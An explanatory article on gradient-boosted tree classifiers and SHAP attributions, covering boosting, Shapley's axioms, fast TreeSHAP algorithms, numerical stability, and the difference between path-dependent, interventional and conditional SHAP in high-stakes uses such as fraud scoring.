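# Explaining gradient-boosted tree classifiers with SHAP values, and what the explanations leave out in high-stakes decisions

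## Boosted tree classifiers and the idea of a SHAP value

A gradient-boosted tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Banks, hospitals and security teams use these models as classifiers, for example to separate fraudulent payments from genuine ones or to predict which kidney patients will reach the end stage of the disease within four years. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values are the usual way to explain a trained model's individual predictions. They give each feature (a column of the data) a number for its share in the prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced SHAP values in 2017, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting the proceeds of a cooperative game.

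Jerome Friedman described gradient boosting in 2001, and *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large benchmark for tabular data, still describes boosted trees as a strong competitor, alongside neural networks and newer foundation models built for tables. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015, for tasks including malware classification, used their library.

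### From one tree to hundreds

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests. A tree for judging logins might test first whether the device is new to the account and then, on the branch for new devices, whether the country is new too. Every login follows one path and ends at one leaf, and the leaf holds a number. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, write a tree as

h(x) = b₁·1[x ∈ R₁] + b₂·1[x ∈ R₂] + … 

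where the leaves cut the space of possible inputs into regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and each bracket equals 1 if case x lies in that region and 0 otherwise. Only one term survives, so the output is the number b attached to the region that contains x.

Boosting builds a long sum of such trees, one at a time. Training starts from a constant F₀, checks how far the current sum is from the known answers, fits a tree to what remains, adds a scaled-down copy of that tree, and repeats. After T rounds the model is

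F(x) = F₀ + η·h₁(x) + η·h₂(x) + … + η·h_T(x)

with η, the learning rate, usually well below 1 so that no single tree dominates. F(x) is the margin: the raw score, in log-odds. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns it into a probability. A margin of 0 means 50 percent, a margin of 2 about 88 percent, and a margin of −4 a little under 2 percent.

For a yes-or-no outcome with the usual loss function, the "remaining error" on a training case is its label (1 or 0) minus the current probability. At a probability of 0.3, a fraudulent login has an error of 0.7 and a genuine one has an error of −0.3. Suppose ten training logins, eight of them fraudulent, fall into one leaf of the next tree, and the model currently gives each a probability of 0.5. Their errors add up to 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. XGBoost divides this by the sum of p(1 − p) over the same cases, here 2.5, plus a constant λ, which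 shrinks the values of leaves with little data. With λ = 1, the leaf value is 3/3.5, about 0.86. If η is 0.1, this tree raises the margin of such logins by 0.086 and leaves the rest of the gap for later trees to reduce.

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all produce a sum of this kind. They differ mostly in how they grow the trees. XGBoost penalises extra leaves and large leaf values, and it learns a default direction at each split for cases in which the feature is missing. Ke, Meng and colleagues designed LightGBM for speed. It sorts feature values into bins, keeps the training cases with large remaining errors while sampling from the rest, and bundles features that are rarely nonzero together. *LightGBM* reports training speedups that reached 20 times or more, at almost the same accuracy. LightGBM also grows its trees leaf by leaf, splitting whichever leaf reduces the loss most, so one side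 of a tree can be far deeper than the other, as Deep and Shallow's *The Gradient Boosters III LightGBM* (2020) explains. CatBoost builds symmetric trees, which use the same test across an entire level, so a tree of depth six has 64 leaves but only six tests. It can also replace a category such as "Portugal" with a smoothed average of the outcomes for that category. During training, it computes this average only from cases earlier in a random ordering, so that a case's own label does not leak into its features. The attribution for "country" in such a model is therefore for a number calculated from past fraud labels. Prokhorenkova and colleagues found that CatBoost had the lowest loss on all nine datasets they tried, by margins ranging from almost zero to 17 percent.

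A single small tree is easy to read, but a prediction from 500 trees of depth six rests on 500 leaves and up to 3,000 tests, with the same feature recurring at different thresholds and alongside different features. Reading the trees one by one helps little, since most of them correct the sum of the earlier ones and mean little alone. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, dismiss the decision path as an explanation for this reason. Ke and colleagues list interpretability among the reasons for the method's popularity, but that description suits a single tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin groups boosted trees with deep neural networks as complex classifiers, which better describes the finished ensemble.

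### Who wants an explanation, and of what kind

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reserves the phrase "high-stakes" for predictions that deeply affect human lives, such as one that leads to parole being wrongly denied. The stakes depend more on the decision than on the model. The same login score might trigger a request for a second password, which takes the customer ten seconds, or lock an account on the day the rent is due. In finance, institutions also have an interest in explainability, which *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, ties to regulatory compliance as well as to accountability and consumer trust.

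People want different things from an explanation depending on their role. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system: its creators, the operators who feed it data and read its output, the executors who make decisions, the subjects of those decisions, the people whose records trained the model, and the examiners who audit it. For a boosted classifier, four groups matter most. Developers want to find faults and improve the score. Analysts, who are operators and often executors as well, must decide what to do about an alert. Auditors and regulators want to know whether the system as a whole behaves acceptably. The people affected want to understand the decision, and perhaps to contest it or get a different one next time.

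These aims can conflict. In a loan example from Tomsett and colleagues, the applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender worries that applicants who know how will game it. The problem is harder in fraud control because some of the people asking for explanations are fraudsters. A person's job title also doesn't determine what they need from an explanation. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) separates the kinds of knowledge a person has from the setting in which that knowledge applies. A fraud analyst, for example, may know the payments trade thoroughly but never have seen a log-odds scale. In practice, developers have often been the main audience. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organisations often kept explanations for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

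An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can inspect, such as a scorecard that adds three points for a new device and two for a new country, so it needs no separate explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate procedure that doesn't change the model. SHAP values for a boosted ensemble are post-hoc explanations.

Rudin regards the difference as fundamental and thinks the word "explanation" is misleading for the post-hoc kind. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and a substitute model can match the scores closely while using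 features that the original does not use. Rudin would call such a model a summary of predictions.

Rudin's criticism seems to apply only partly to SHAP. SHAP evaluates the ensemble itself, not a second model trained to imitate it, and the numbers for a given case add up exactly to the ensemble's output. Her worry about an explanation that agrees with the model only 90% of the time therefore does not arise in that form. Her complaint that explanations can leave out too much is harder to dismiss, because SHAP reduces thousands of tests to one number per feature. She would prefer an interpretable model from the start, and whether that reduces accuracy is an empirical question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree with her that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they think ensembles and deep networks have to be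 explained with a simpler approximation.

### Shapley's rule

Shapley's problem had nothing to do with prediction. Several players can earn a sum of money together, and every smaller group of them could have earned some other sum. How much of the total should each player receive? Write v(S) for what a coalition S can earn without the others. Now let the players enter a room one at a time and credit each with the amount by which v rises on entry. The credit depends on who is already inside, so take the average over every possible order of arrival. In a 1967 paper, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With n players the formula is

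φᵢ(v) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The bracket is player i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can do so in |S|! ways, and the players after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three players, joining an empty room has weight 1/3, joining either one of the others has 1/6, and arriving last has 1/3. So "at random" does not make every coalition equally likely. It makes every coalition size equally likely.

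Shapley justified this way of averaging by writing down the conditions a reasonable division should satisfy and proving that only one formula satisfies them. Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* states these conditions as three axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what all the players earn together, and a player who never changes any coalition's earnings gets nothing.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players relabels the shares and does nothing else, so two players who contribute identically receive the same.
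- Linearity: if the players take part in two games and someone adds the payoffs together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of the shares in the two.

The third is less obviously about fairness than the other two, but it is very convenient for boosted trees. The margin is a sum over trees, so its Shapley values are sums of the individual trees' Shapley values, and fast exact algorithms rely on this.

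### From players to features

To apply the rule to a prediction, we treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. A boosted classifier has no output for a login with only some of its features, so we need a way to handle the features outside the coalition. One early method, Shapley regression values, trained a new model on each subset of the features, which means more than a million models for 20 features. Another, Shapley sampling values, kept the one model, replaced the missing features with values drawn from the training data, and averaged the model's output.

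Lundberg and Lee defined the payoff v(S) as the conditional expectation E[f(z) | z_S], the average output of the model f over cases that share the known feature values. With no features known, this is the plain average E[f(z)], which they call the base value. The SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game. Revealing the features one at a time moves the expected output from the base value to the actual output, and a feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all orders of revealing the features.

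"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) devotes much of its length to why SHAP values are preferable to the alternatives. It shows that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. One of these is the popular LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case. The paper proves that, within this family, only SHAP values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy requires the constant and the terms to sum to the model's output. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the second must not be smaller. The proof adapts earlier results from game theory, including one by Young from 1985.

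*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees unique SHAP values only for a value function fixed in advance, and leaves the choice of that function open. Two analysts who fill in the unknown features differently can therefore get different SHAP values for the same prediction.

### One login by hand

Take a login-risk model with two features: whether the device is new to the account and whether the country is. Its margin is 2 if both are new and 0 otherwise. Half of all logins come from a new device and half from a new country, independently of each other. (No real service has traffic like that, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

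A quarter of logins have both features, so the base value is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. A login from a new device in a new country has a margin of 2. If only the device is known to be new, the country is new half the time, so the expected margin is 1. It is also 1 if only the country is known to be new. The four payoffs are therefore 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with either one alone, and 2 with both. The two features can be revealed in either order.

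| Order of revealing | Credit to new device | Credit to new country |
|---|---|---|
| Device first | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Country first | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.75. The two values sum to 1.5, which is the output of 2 minus the base value of 0.5, as local accuracy requires.

The SHAP values here are in log-odds, so a value of 0.75 multiplies the odds of fraud by e^0.75, or about 2.1. People can misread this as a rise of 75 percentage points. The base value corresponds to odds of about 1.65 to 1, and two contributions of 0.75 raise them to about 7.4 to 1, which is a margin of 2 and a probability of 88 percent.

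Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used a medical version of the same game to test whether people would choose the equal split unprompted. They showed 34 online workers a small tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's disease risk from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. (The numbers are those of the login model times 40.) The most common answer was the SHAP answer, 30 each. Some people gave more to fever, the first test in the tree, and fewer gave more to cough. This is modest support for the equal split, because the study used one tree with two features and asked people to share credit, not to make a decision about a patient.

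Suppose the login score has locked someone's account. From the two SHAP values, the developer can see that both features counted and in which direction, which may be enough to rule out a bug. The analyst can see where to start looking. But the auditor wants the rule, and the customer wants to know whether logging in from the old phone would have avoided the lock. It would have, since the margin would then be 0, but nobody could work that out from 0.75 and 0.75 alone. Whether SHAP values make a boosted classifier explainable enough therefore depends on who needs the explanation and for which decision.

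## How SHAP values are computed for trees

Shapley's formula uses the payoff of every coalition, and M features form 2^M coalitions. The two-feature login model had four. A model with 30 features has more than a billion, and with 500 trees of 64 leaves each, calculating the values directly for one login takes roughly 34 trillion leaf evaluations. Sampling some of the coalitions takes less computation but gives noisy answers. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, estimated that low-noise sampled values for their kidney-disease data (10,745 patient visits, 333 features) would have taken almost two days of processor time.

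Boosted trees make most of this work unnecessary. Shapley's linearity axiom lets a program explain each tree separately and add up the results. Within a tree, whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the tests along the path to that leaf. A tree of depth six has at most six features on any path, so the program needs to evaluate at most 2^6 = 64 distinct coalitions per leaf, however many columns the data have. Features not on the path get a share of zero from that leaf.

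### Path-dependent SHAP on the login tree

The login model can be written as a small tree. The root tests whether the device is new, and logins from a known device go to a leaf with the value 0. For logins from a new device, a second node tests whether the country is also new, and leads to a leaf with the value 2 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the training data held 1,000 logins, of which 500 came from a new device, and 250 of those 500 also came from a new country.

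A trained tree stores such counts at its nodes, and path-dependent SHAP uses them to deal with unknown features. If a test concerns a known feature, the login follows its own branch. If the feature is unknown, the login goes down both branches, and the output is the average of the two results, weighted by the share of training logins that took each branch. For a login from a new device in a new country:

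- With neither feature known, the login divides at both tests. The leaf with the value 2 gets a weight of 500/1,000 × 250/500 = 1/4, so the output is 0.5.
- With only the device known, the whole login takes the new-device branch and divides at the second test. The output is 250/500 × 2 = 1.
- With only the country known, the login divides at the root. Half of it ends at 0 and the other half goes on to 2, so the output is 1.
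- With both known, the output is 2.

These are the four payoffs from the calculation by hand, so each feature again gets 0.75.

Repeating this walk for every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, sends all the coalitions down the tree together. At each test, the coalitions that contain the feature take the login's own branch, and the others divide between the two branches. To track the coalitions, the program needs only the weight that has reached a node for each coalition size, because Shapley's formula treats all coalitions of one size alike. The EXTEND step adds a feature to this record on the way down. The UNWIND step removes a feature, which is necessary when a path tests the same feature twice. The program also uses UNWIND at each leaf, where it removes the features one at a time to find what each contributed.

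For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, this cuts the time to explain one prediction from the order of TL2^M to TLD². In the 500-tree example, that is a little over a million steps instead of 34 trillion. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

### One leaf as a product

Later algorithms start from a more compact description of the same game. Take a leaf with the value b. At each test on the way to it, let w be the share of training cases that took the branch towards the leaf. With no features known, the leaf contributes

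R∅ = b × (the product of all w along the path)

Learning feature i multiplies this by a factor qᵢ. If the case passes every test on feature i along the path, its weight at those tests goes from w up to 1, so qᵢ is the product of 1/w over those tests. If the case fails one of them, it cannot reach the leaf, and qᵢ is 0. For any coalition S, the leaf then contributes

R_S = R∅ × (the product of qᵢ over the features i in S)

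In the login tree, only the leaf with the value 2 contributes. Its R∅ is 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5, and the factor for each of the two features is 2. Multiplying R∅ by the factors of the known features gives the same values as before: 0.5 with neither feature known, 1 with either one alone, and 2 with both.

When feature i joins coalition S, the leaf's contribution changes by R_S × (qᵢ − 1). What remains is to average over the coalitions with Shapley's weights. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, do this with a polynomial that has one factor per feature. On a path with three features, the credit for the third depends on

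(q₁ + y)(q₂ + y) = q₁q₂ + (q₁ + q₂)·y + y²

Each coefficient corresponds to one coalition size. The coefficient q₁q₂ is for the coalition of both other features, q₁ + q₂ is for the two coalitions with one of them, and the 1 in front of y² is for the empty coalition. Shapley's rule averages within each size and then across sizes, which gives (q₁q₂ + (q₁ + q₂)/2 + 1)/3. Multiplying this by R∅ × (q₃ − 1) gives this leaf's contribution to the third feature's SHAP value.

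The polynomials save time because the program can add together those of all leaves below the same test and apply Shapley's weights once to the sum. The polynomials must have the same degree before they are added. If the path to one leaf tests three features and the path to its neighbour tests five, the program multiplies the first leaf's polynomial by (1 + y) twice. Each factor of (1 + y) represents a feature with q = 1, which has no effect on the leaf, and adding such a feature leaves the Shapley values of the others unchanged. The running time falls to O(TLD).

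### Averaging over a participation probability

The same average can do without coalition sizes. Suppose that each of the other features is known with probability p, independently of the rest. It then multiplies the leaf's contribution by qⱼ with probability p and leaves it alone otherwise, so the expected effect of learning feature i is

Bᵢ(p) = R∅ × (qᵢ − 1) × (the product of 1 − p + p·qⱼ over the other features j on the path)

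Game theorists call this a weighted Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who studied voting power in the 1960s. Averaging it over every p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ Bᵢ(p) dp

To see why, we can give each player a random arrival time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, and when a player arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. With n players, the probability that only a particular coalition of k others has arrived is p^k·(1 − p)^(n−1−k). Integrating this over p from 0 to 1 gives k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula.

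For the new device in the login example, B(p) = 0.5 × (2 − 1) × (1 − p + 2p) = 0.5 + 0.5p. B(p) rises from 0.5 when the country is never known (p = 0) to 1 when it is always known (p = 1), and its average over that range is 0.75.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature can compute such an integral exactly. It takes a weighted sum of a function's values at n specific points, and it is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2n − 1. If a path contains at most d different features, B(p) has degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. In the login tree, B(p) is a straight line, so its value at the single point p = ½ gives the integral, 0.75.

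*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) applied this idea to tree explanations. Its TreeGrad algorithm computes B(p) for all features in one pass over a tree, and TreeGrad-Shap repeats the pass at each required point. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, May 2026) fixed the number of points at eight for every tree. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method is algebraically the same as TreeGrad-Shap for ordinary SHAP values. Eight points give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features but leave an error on longer paths. Even in an ensemble with up to 48 features on a path, Wettenstein and colleagues found this error too small to show in single-precision arithmetic, which resolves differences of about one part in ten million.

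### Speed and rounding error

The last column below shows the result of each formula for the ensemble of 500 trees of depth six, with 30 features. The counts leave out constant factors, which differ between the methods.

| Method | Order of running time per prediction | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | T × L × 2^M | 34 trillion |
| TreeSHAP (2018) | T × L × D² | 1,152,000 |
| Linear TreeShap (2022) | T × L × D | 192,000 |
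| TreeGrad-Shap (2026) | T × L × d/2 | 96,000 |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP (2026) | T × L × 8 points | 256,000 |

By this count, eight points are more than shallow trees need. But a fixed number suits processors that can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Quadrature-TreeSHAP handles four points at a time on a CPU and 32 on a GPU. In a comparison of Python versions, it was more than twice as fast as TreeGrad-Shap on all nine models that both could handle.

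Wettenstein and colleagues measured speedups of 1.06 to 10.59 times over the older TreeSHAP code in XGBoost, with a median of 3.84, across 12 ensembles on a CPU. The largest gain came from trees 52 levels deep. For the four ensembles of depth six, a more usual size, the speedup never exceeded 2.26. With 1,000 trees of depth 16 trained on census data, the time to explain 1,000 people fell from 7.8 seconds to 1.3. An explanation now takes around a millisecond per case, so computing time is hardly a reason to leave a fraud alert unexplained.

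The methods differ more in numerical accuracy than in speed. Linear TreeShap is exact in theory, but Li and colleagues found that its error could be up to 10^15 times that of TreeGrad-Shap. Linear TreeShap's code stores each polynomial as its values at preset points, and applying Shapley's weights then involves inverting a matrix of powers of those points. The matrix's condition number, which measures how much small errors can grow, rises exponentially with tree depth and exceeds 100,000 by depth 20.

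The original TreeSHAP has a milder form of the problem. Its intermediate terms are large and nearly cancel, so the result can be mostly rounding error. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Wettenstein and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's values became unstable when the trees were deeper than 32 levels. In the quadrature version, the factors 1 − p + p·qⱼ are never negative, so multiplying them causes no such cancellation.

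A fraud model with trees of depth six is not at risk from this. The risk is greater for trees that grow leaf by leaf, as LightGBM's do. When Wettenstein and colleagues grew XGBoost trees in a similar way, with a limit of 512 leaves, the deepest trees had between 20 and 52 levels.

### What the libraries compute

XGBoost switched to Quadrature-TreeSHAP in version 3.3.0, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Users run the same command as before. The switch also affects many people who never call XGBoost's own function, because the popular shap package relies on XGBoost for path-dependent calculations on XGBoost models. XGBoost's documentation page *Prediction* describes a separate option, approx_contribs, which uses an approximate method instead of SHAP.

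XGBoost also weights the branches differently from the textbook description. The description above used row counts, but an older manual page for XGBoost's R version, *predict.xgb.Booster.Rd*, specifies "hessian weights" for the expected output. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Hessian of a training case is p(1 − p), which also appears in the leaf values. A case that the model gave a probability of 50 percent during training has a weight of 0.25, and a case at 99 percent has a weight of about 0.01. Uncertain cases can therefore count about 25 times as much as near-certain ones, and the base value may differ from the average margin of the training data.

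CatBoost follows the 2018 algorithm, according to CatBoost's *ShapValues*. In a symmetric tree, two cases that end at the same leaf have the same result on every test in the tree, so they must have the same path-dependent SHAP values. CatBoost can therefore calculate the values once for each leaf and look them up. By default, it calculates each row's values directly only when there are fewer rows to explain than leaves in an average tree. Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that LightGBM and XGBoost had each merged an implementation of the original TreeSHAP.

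### Exact for one value function

"Exact" here means that a program computes the Shapley values of a specified game with no error beyond rounding. Because there is no sampling noise, the same model and case give the same answer every time. The values and the base value add up to the margin, which is an easy and worthwhile check for a developer to run. XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* lists, among the changes in version 3.4.0, a fix to the SHAP code for one type of graphics processor.

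None of this makes the game the right one. In a version of the login example where new devices and new countries tend to occur together, 500 of the 1,000 training logins come from a new device, 500 from a new country, and 400 from both. The tree that tests the device first then has payoffs of 0.8 with nothing known, 1.6 with the device known, 1 with the country known, and 2 with both known. The SHAP values are 0.9 for the device and 0.3 for the country.

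A tree with the country test at the root instead gives every login the same margin as before, and because the counts are symmetric, there is no reason in the training data to prefer either tree. But the SHAP values swap, to 0.3 for the device and 0.9 for the country. Both sets of values are exact, yet an analyst using them to decide which signal to look into first would get opposite advice from two classifiers with identical outputs. In a large ensemble, trees with different split orders may partly even this out, but that isn't guaranteed. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that path-dependent SHAP can explain equivalent trees differently, and they attribute its popularity to its efficiency. Interventional and conditional SHAP use other rules to fill in the unknown features and can give different values again.

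### From log-odds to probabilities

The fast algorithms all work on the margin, and contributions that add up on the margin do not add up as probabilities. In the original login example, the base value of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62 percent. Adding the first contribution of 0.75 raises the margin to 1.25 and the probability to 78 percent. Adding the second, also 0.75, raises them to 2 and 88 percent. The two equal SHAP values raise the probability by about 16 points and then about 10, and which feature is credited with the larger increase depends only on which one the reader adds first.

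The same contribution barely changes the probability when the margin is far from zero. SHAP's *Catboost tutorial* shows a case with a margin of 5.813, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7 percent. Removing a contribution of 0.75 would lower that probability by a third of a percentage point. Fraud scores are usually at the low end of the scale. At a margin of −7, adding a contribution of 0.75 raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.19 percent. This doubles the risk, but the probability may still be far below any threshold for action.

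The base value can similarly be mistaken for the average fraud rate. In the login model, three quarters of logins have a probability of 50 percent and one quarter have 88 percent, so the average is just under 60 percent. Applying the logistic function to the base value gives 62 percent instead, because the base value averages the log-odds before they are converted to probabilities.

One can define the game in probabilities from the start. Each of the two login features then gets about 14 percentage points, which a customer or a judge would find easier to read. However, a program can no longer use the shortcut that makes TreeSHAP fast, which is to explain the trees one by one and add up the results.

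### From single predictions to global rankings

Auditors and developers often want to know which features matter to the model overall. Before SHAP, the usual measure for trees was gain, the total reduction in training error from all the splits on a feature. Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that gain can fall when a feature becomes more important. Their example was the fever-and-cough tree, in which the risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. A second tree adds 10 points to the risk of anyone with a cough, so cough matters more there. As a result, the training procedure splits on cough first in the second tree, and cough's gain falls.

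With one patient at each combination of symptoms, the figures come out as follows, with gain measured in squared error.

| | Fever, first tree | Cough, first tree | Fever, second tree | Cough, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1,600 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,500 |
| Average size of SHAP value | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Cough's gain drops from 3,200 to 2,500, below fever's, because gain depends on where the tests sit in the tree. When two features work only in combination, most of the error disappears at the lower split, so the feature tested there gets most of the gain. An earlier method for explaining single predictions, which Ando Saabas posted online in 2014, has the same weakness. It follows the tree from the root and credits each test with the change in expected output. In the login tree it gives 0.5 to the device and 1 to the country, which reflects only one of the two orders that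 SHAP averages.

The SHAP ranking in the table orders features by their mean absolute SHAP value across all cases. It avoids gain's inconsistency, but it combines how strongly a feature acts with how often, so it can understate features that matter only in rare cases. Suppose a stolen-card flag adds 3 to the margin of one payment in a thousand and almost nothing to the rest. Its average is about 0.003, far below that of a time-of-day feature that shifts every payment's margin by 0.05. The flag would appear near the bottom of a bar chart of these averages, although it decides the outcome for a few customers.

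Lundberg and colleagues designed the summary plot to show such cases. Each feature has a row, and each person is a dot in that row, placed at their SHAP value and coloured by whether the feature's value is high or low. In a model of 20-year mortality trained on an American health survey, many medical measurements have long tails to the right and almost none to the left. This means an abnormal result can raise a person's predicted risk a great deal, but no result lowers it as much.

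The 2019 paper also applied the method to a model's errors, using an option that treats the features as independent. The model predicted how long hospital procedures would last, and the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the records. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the share of the error that SHAP assigned to the room 6 feature changed visibly when the swap occurred. A similar plot for general anaesthesia revealed a real and previously unnoticed fault, a temporary misconfiguration of the hospital's record system.

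## What it means to leave a feature out

Path-dependent SHAP uses counts stored in the trees to fill in unknown features, so two trees that give every login the same margin can have different SHAP values. Interventional and conditional SHAP do not use those counts. The clearest difference between these two methods is that conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature the model never uses, while interventional SHAP cannot.

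### Three value functions

Let x be the case to explain, f the model's margin and S the set of known features. For path-dependent SHAP, the walk down each tree gives the payoff v(S). At a test on feature j,

v(S) = v_own(S) if j is in S

v(S) = (n_L/n) · v_L(S) + (n_R/n) · v_R(S) if j is not in S

Here v_own is the payoff of the branch that x takes, v_L and v_R are the payoffs of the left and right branches, and n_L and n_R are the numbers of training cases, out of n, that went left and right. At a leaf, the payoff is the leaf's value. The result is the average output the trees would have if every test on an unknown feature split the case between its branches in the same proportions as it split the training data.

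Interventional SHAP, which many papers call marginal, uses

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where R stands for the remaining features. A program takes a row of background data, overwrites the known features with the values from x, runs the model, and averages the outputs over all the rows. The unknown features come from the same row, so they keep their relations to each other. As *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out, the method breaks only their relation to the known features. This payoff suits a developer who wants to know how the output responds when someone sets certain inputs and leaves the others as they usually come.

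Conditional SHAP, also called observational, keeps Lundberg and Lee's original payoff:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the margin a person should expect if the known values were all they knew about the case.

The three payoffs are equal when features are independent, so the choice between them did not matter in the original login example, but features in real data are rarely independent.

### One function, two trees

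In a 100-login version of the earlier example with correlated features, 40 logins come from a new device in a new country, 10 from a new device only, 10 from a new country only, and 40 from neither. The margin is again 2 if both the device and the country are new, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the interventional and conditional results for a login with both features beside the path-dependent ones.

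| Variant | Nothing known | Device known | Country known | Both known | SHAP value, device | SHAP value, country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests device first | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests country first | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

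If only the device is known, interventional SHAP copies the country from all 100 logins. Half of them have a new country, so the payoff is 1. Conditional SHAP looks only at the 50 logins from a new device, 40 of which also have a new country, and the payoff is 1.6. Path-dependent SHAP mixes the two. In the tree that tests the device first, knowing the device gives the conditional payoff, because the counts at the second test cover only logins from new devices. Knowing the country gives the interventional payoff, because the root divides every login in half regardless of the country. The two features therefore get different credit for no reason except their position in the tree. (Interventional and conditional SHAP agree here only because the example treats the two features symmetrically.)

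The mismatch does not shrink with more data, because a million logins in the same proportions would give the same 0.9 and 0.3. CatBoost's symmetric trees don't remove it either, since a symmetric tree that splits on device first and country second has the same payoffs.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two trees that compute the same function of two features. They chose the data so that the two possible first splits were almost equally good by the usual criteria, which means a training program could plausibly produce either tree. For at least 27 percent of cases, path-dependent SHAP ranked the features in opposite orders for the two trees. With their numbers, the two features get about −0.49 and −0.25 from one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 from the other. Interventional SHAP gives about −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees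 because it depends only on the model's outputs, as does conditional SHAP. For anyone who has to defend a ranking of features, this seems a good reason not to use path-dependent values when the features are correlated.

### Credit for a feature the model does not use

Another model gives a margin of 2 to any login from a new device and 0 to all others, regardless of country. Its base value over the same 100 logins is 1. For a login from a new device in a new country, the margin is 2 once the device is known, so the variants can differ only in the value they assign when the country alone is known.

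When only the country is known, interventional SHAP draws the device from all 100 logins, half of which come from new devices, so the payoff stays at 1. The device gets 1 and the country gets 0. Conditional SHAP draws the device from only the 50 logins from a new country. Of these, 40 come from a new device, so the payoff is 1.6. The country then gets (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, and the device gets (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The country's 0.3 comes entirely from its correlation with the device. If every login from a new country also came from a new device, and vice versa, the country's share would rise to 0.5.

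The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP matters when a feature stands in for a protected trait, such as race. Suppose a lender removes the trait from a credit model but keeps a column that correlates with it. Interventional SHAP gives the trait a value of 0, however close the correlation. This correctly reflects that the model does not use the trait as an input, but it does not show that the scores are unrelated to the trait. Conditional SHAP gives the trait some credit if the auditor has data on it for the people in the dataset.

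Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it correlates with features the model did use. Including it in the conditional explanation also lowered the importance of the other features. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but they add that simpler checks, such as correlation analysis, can also find features that stand in for it.

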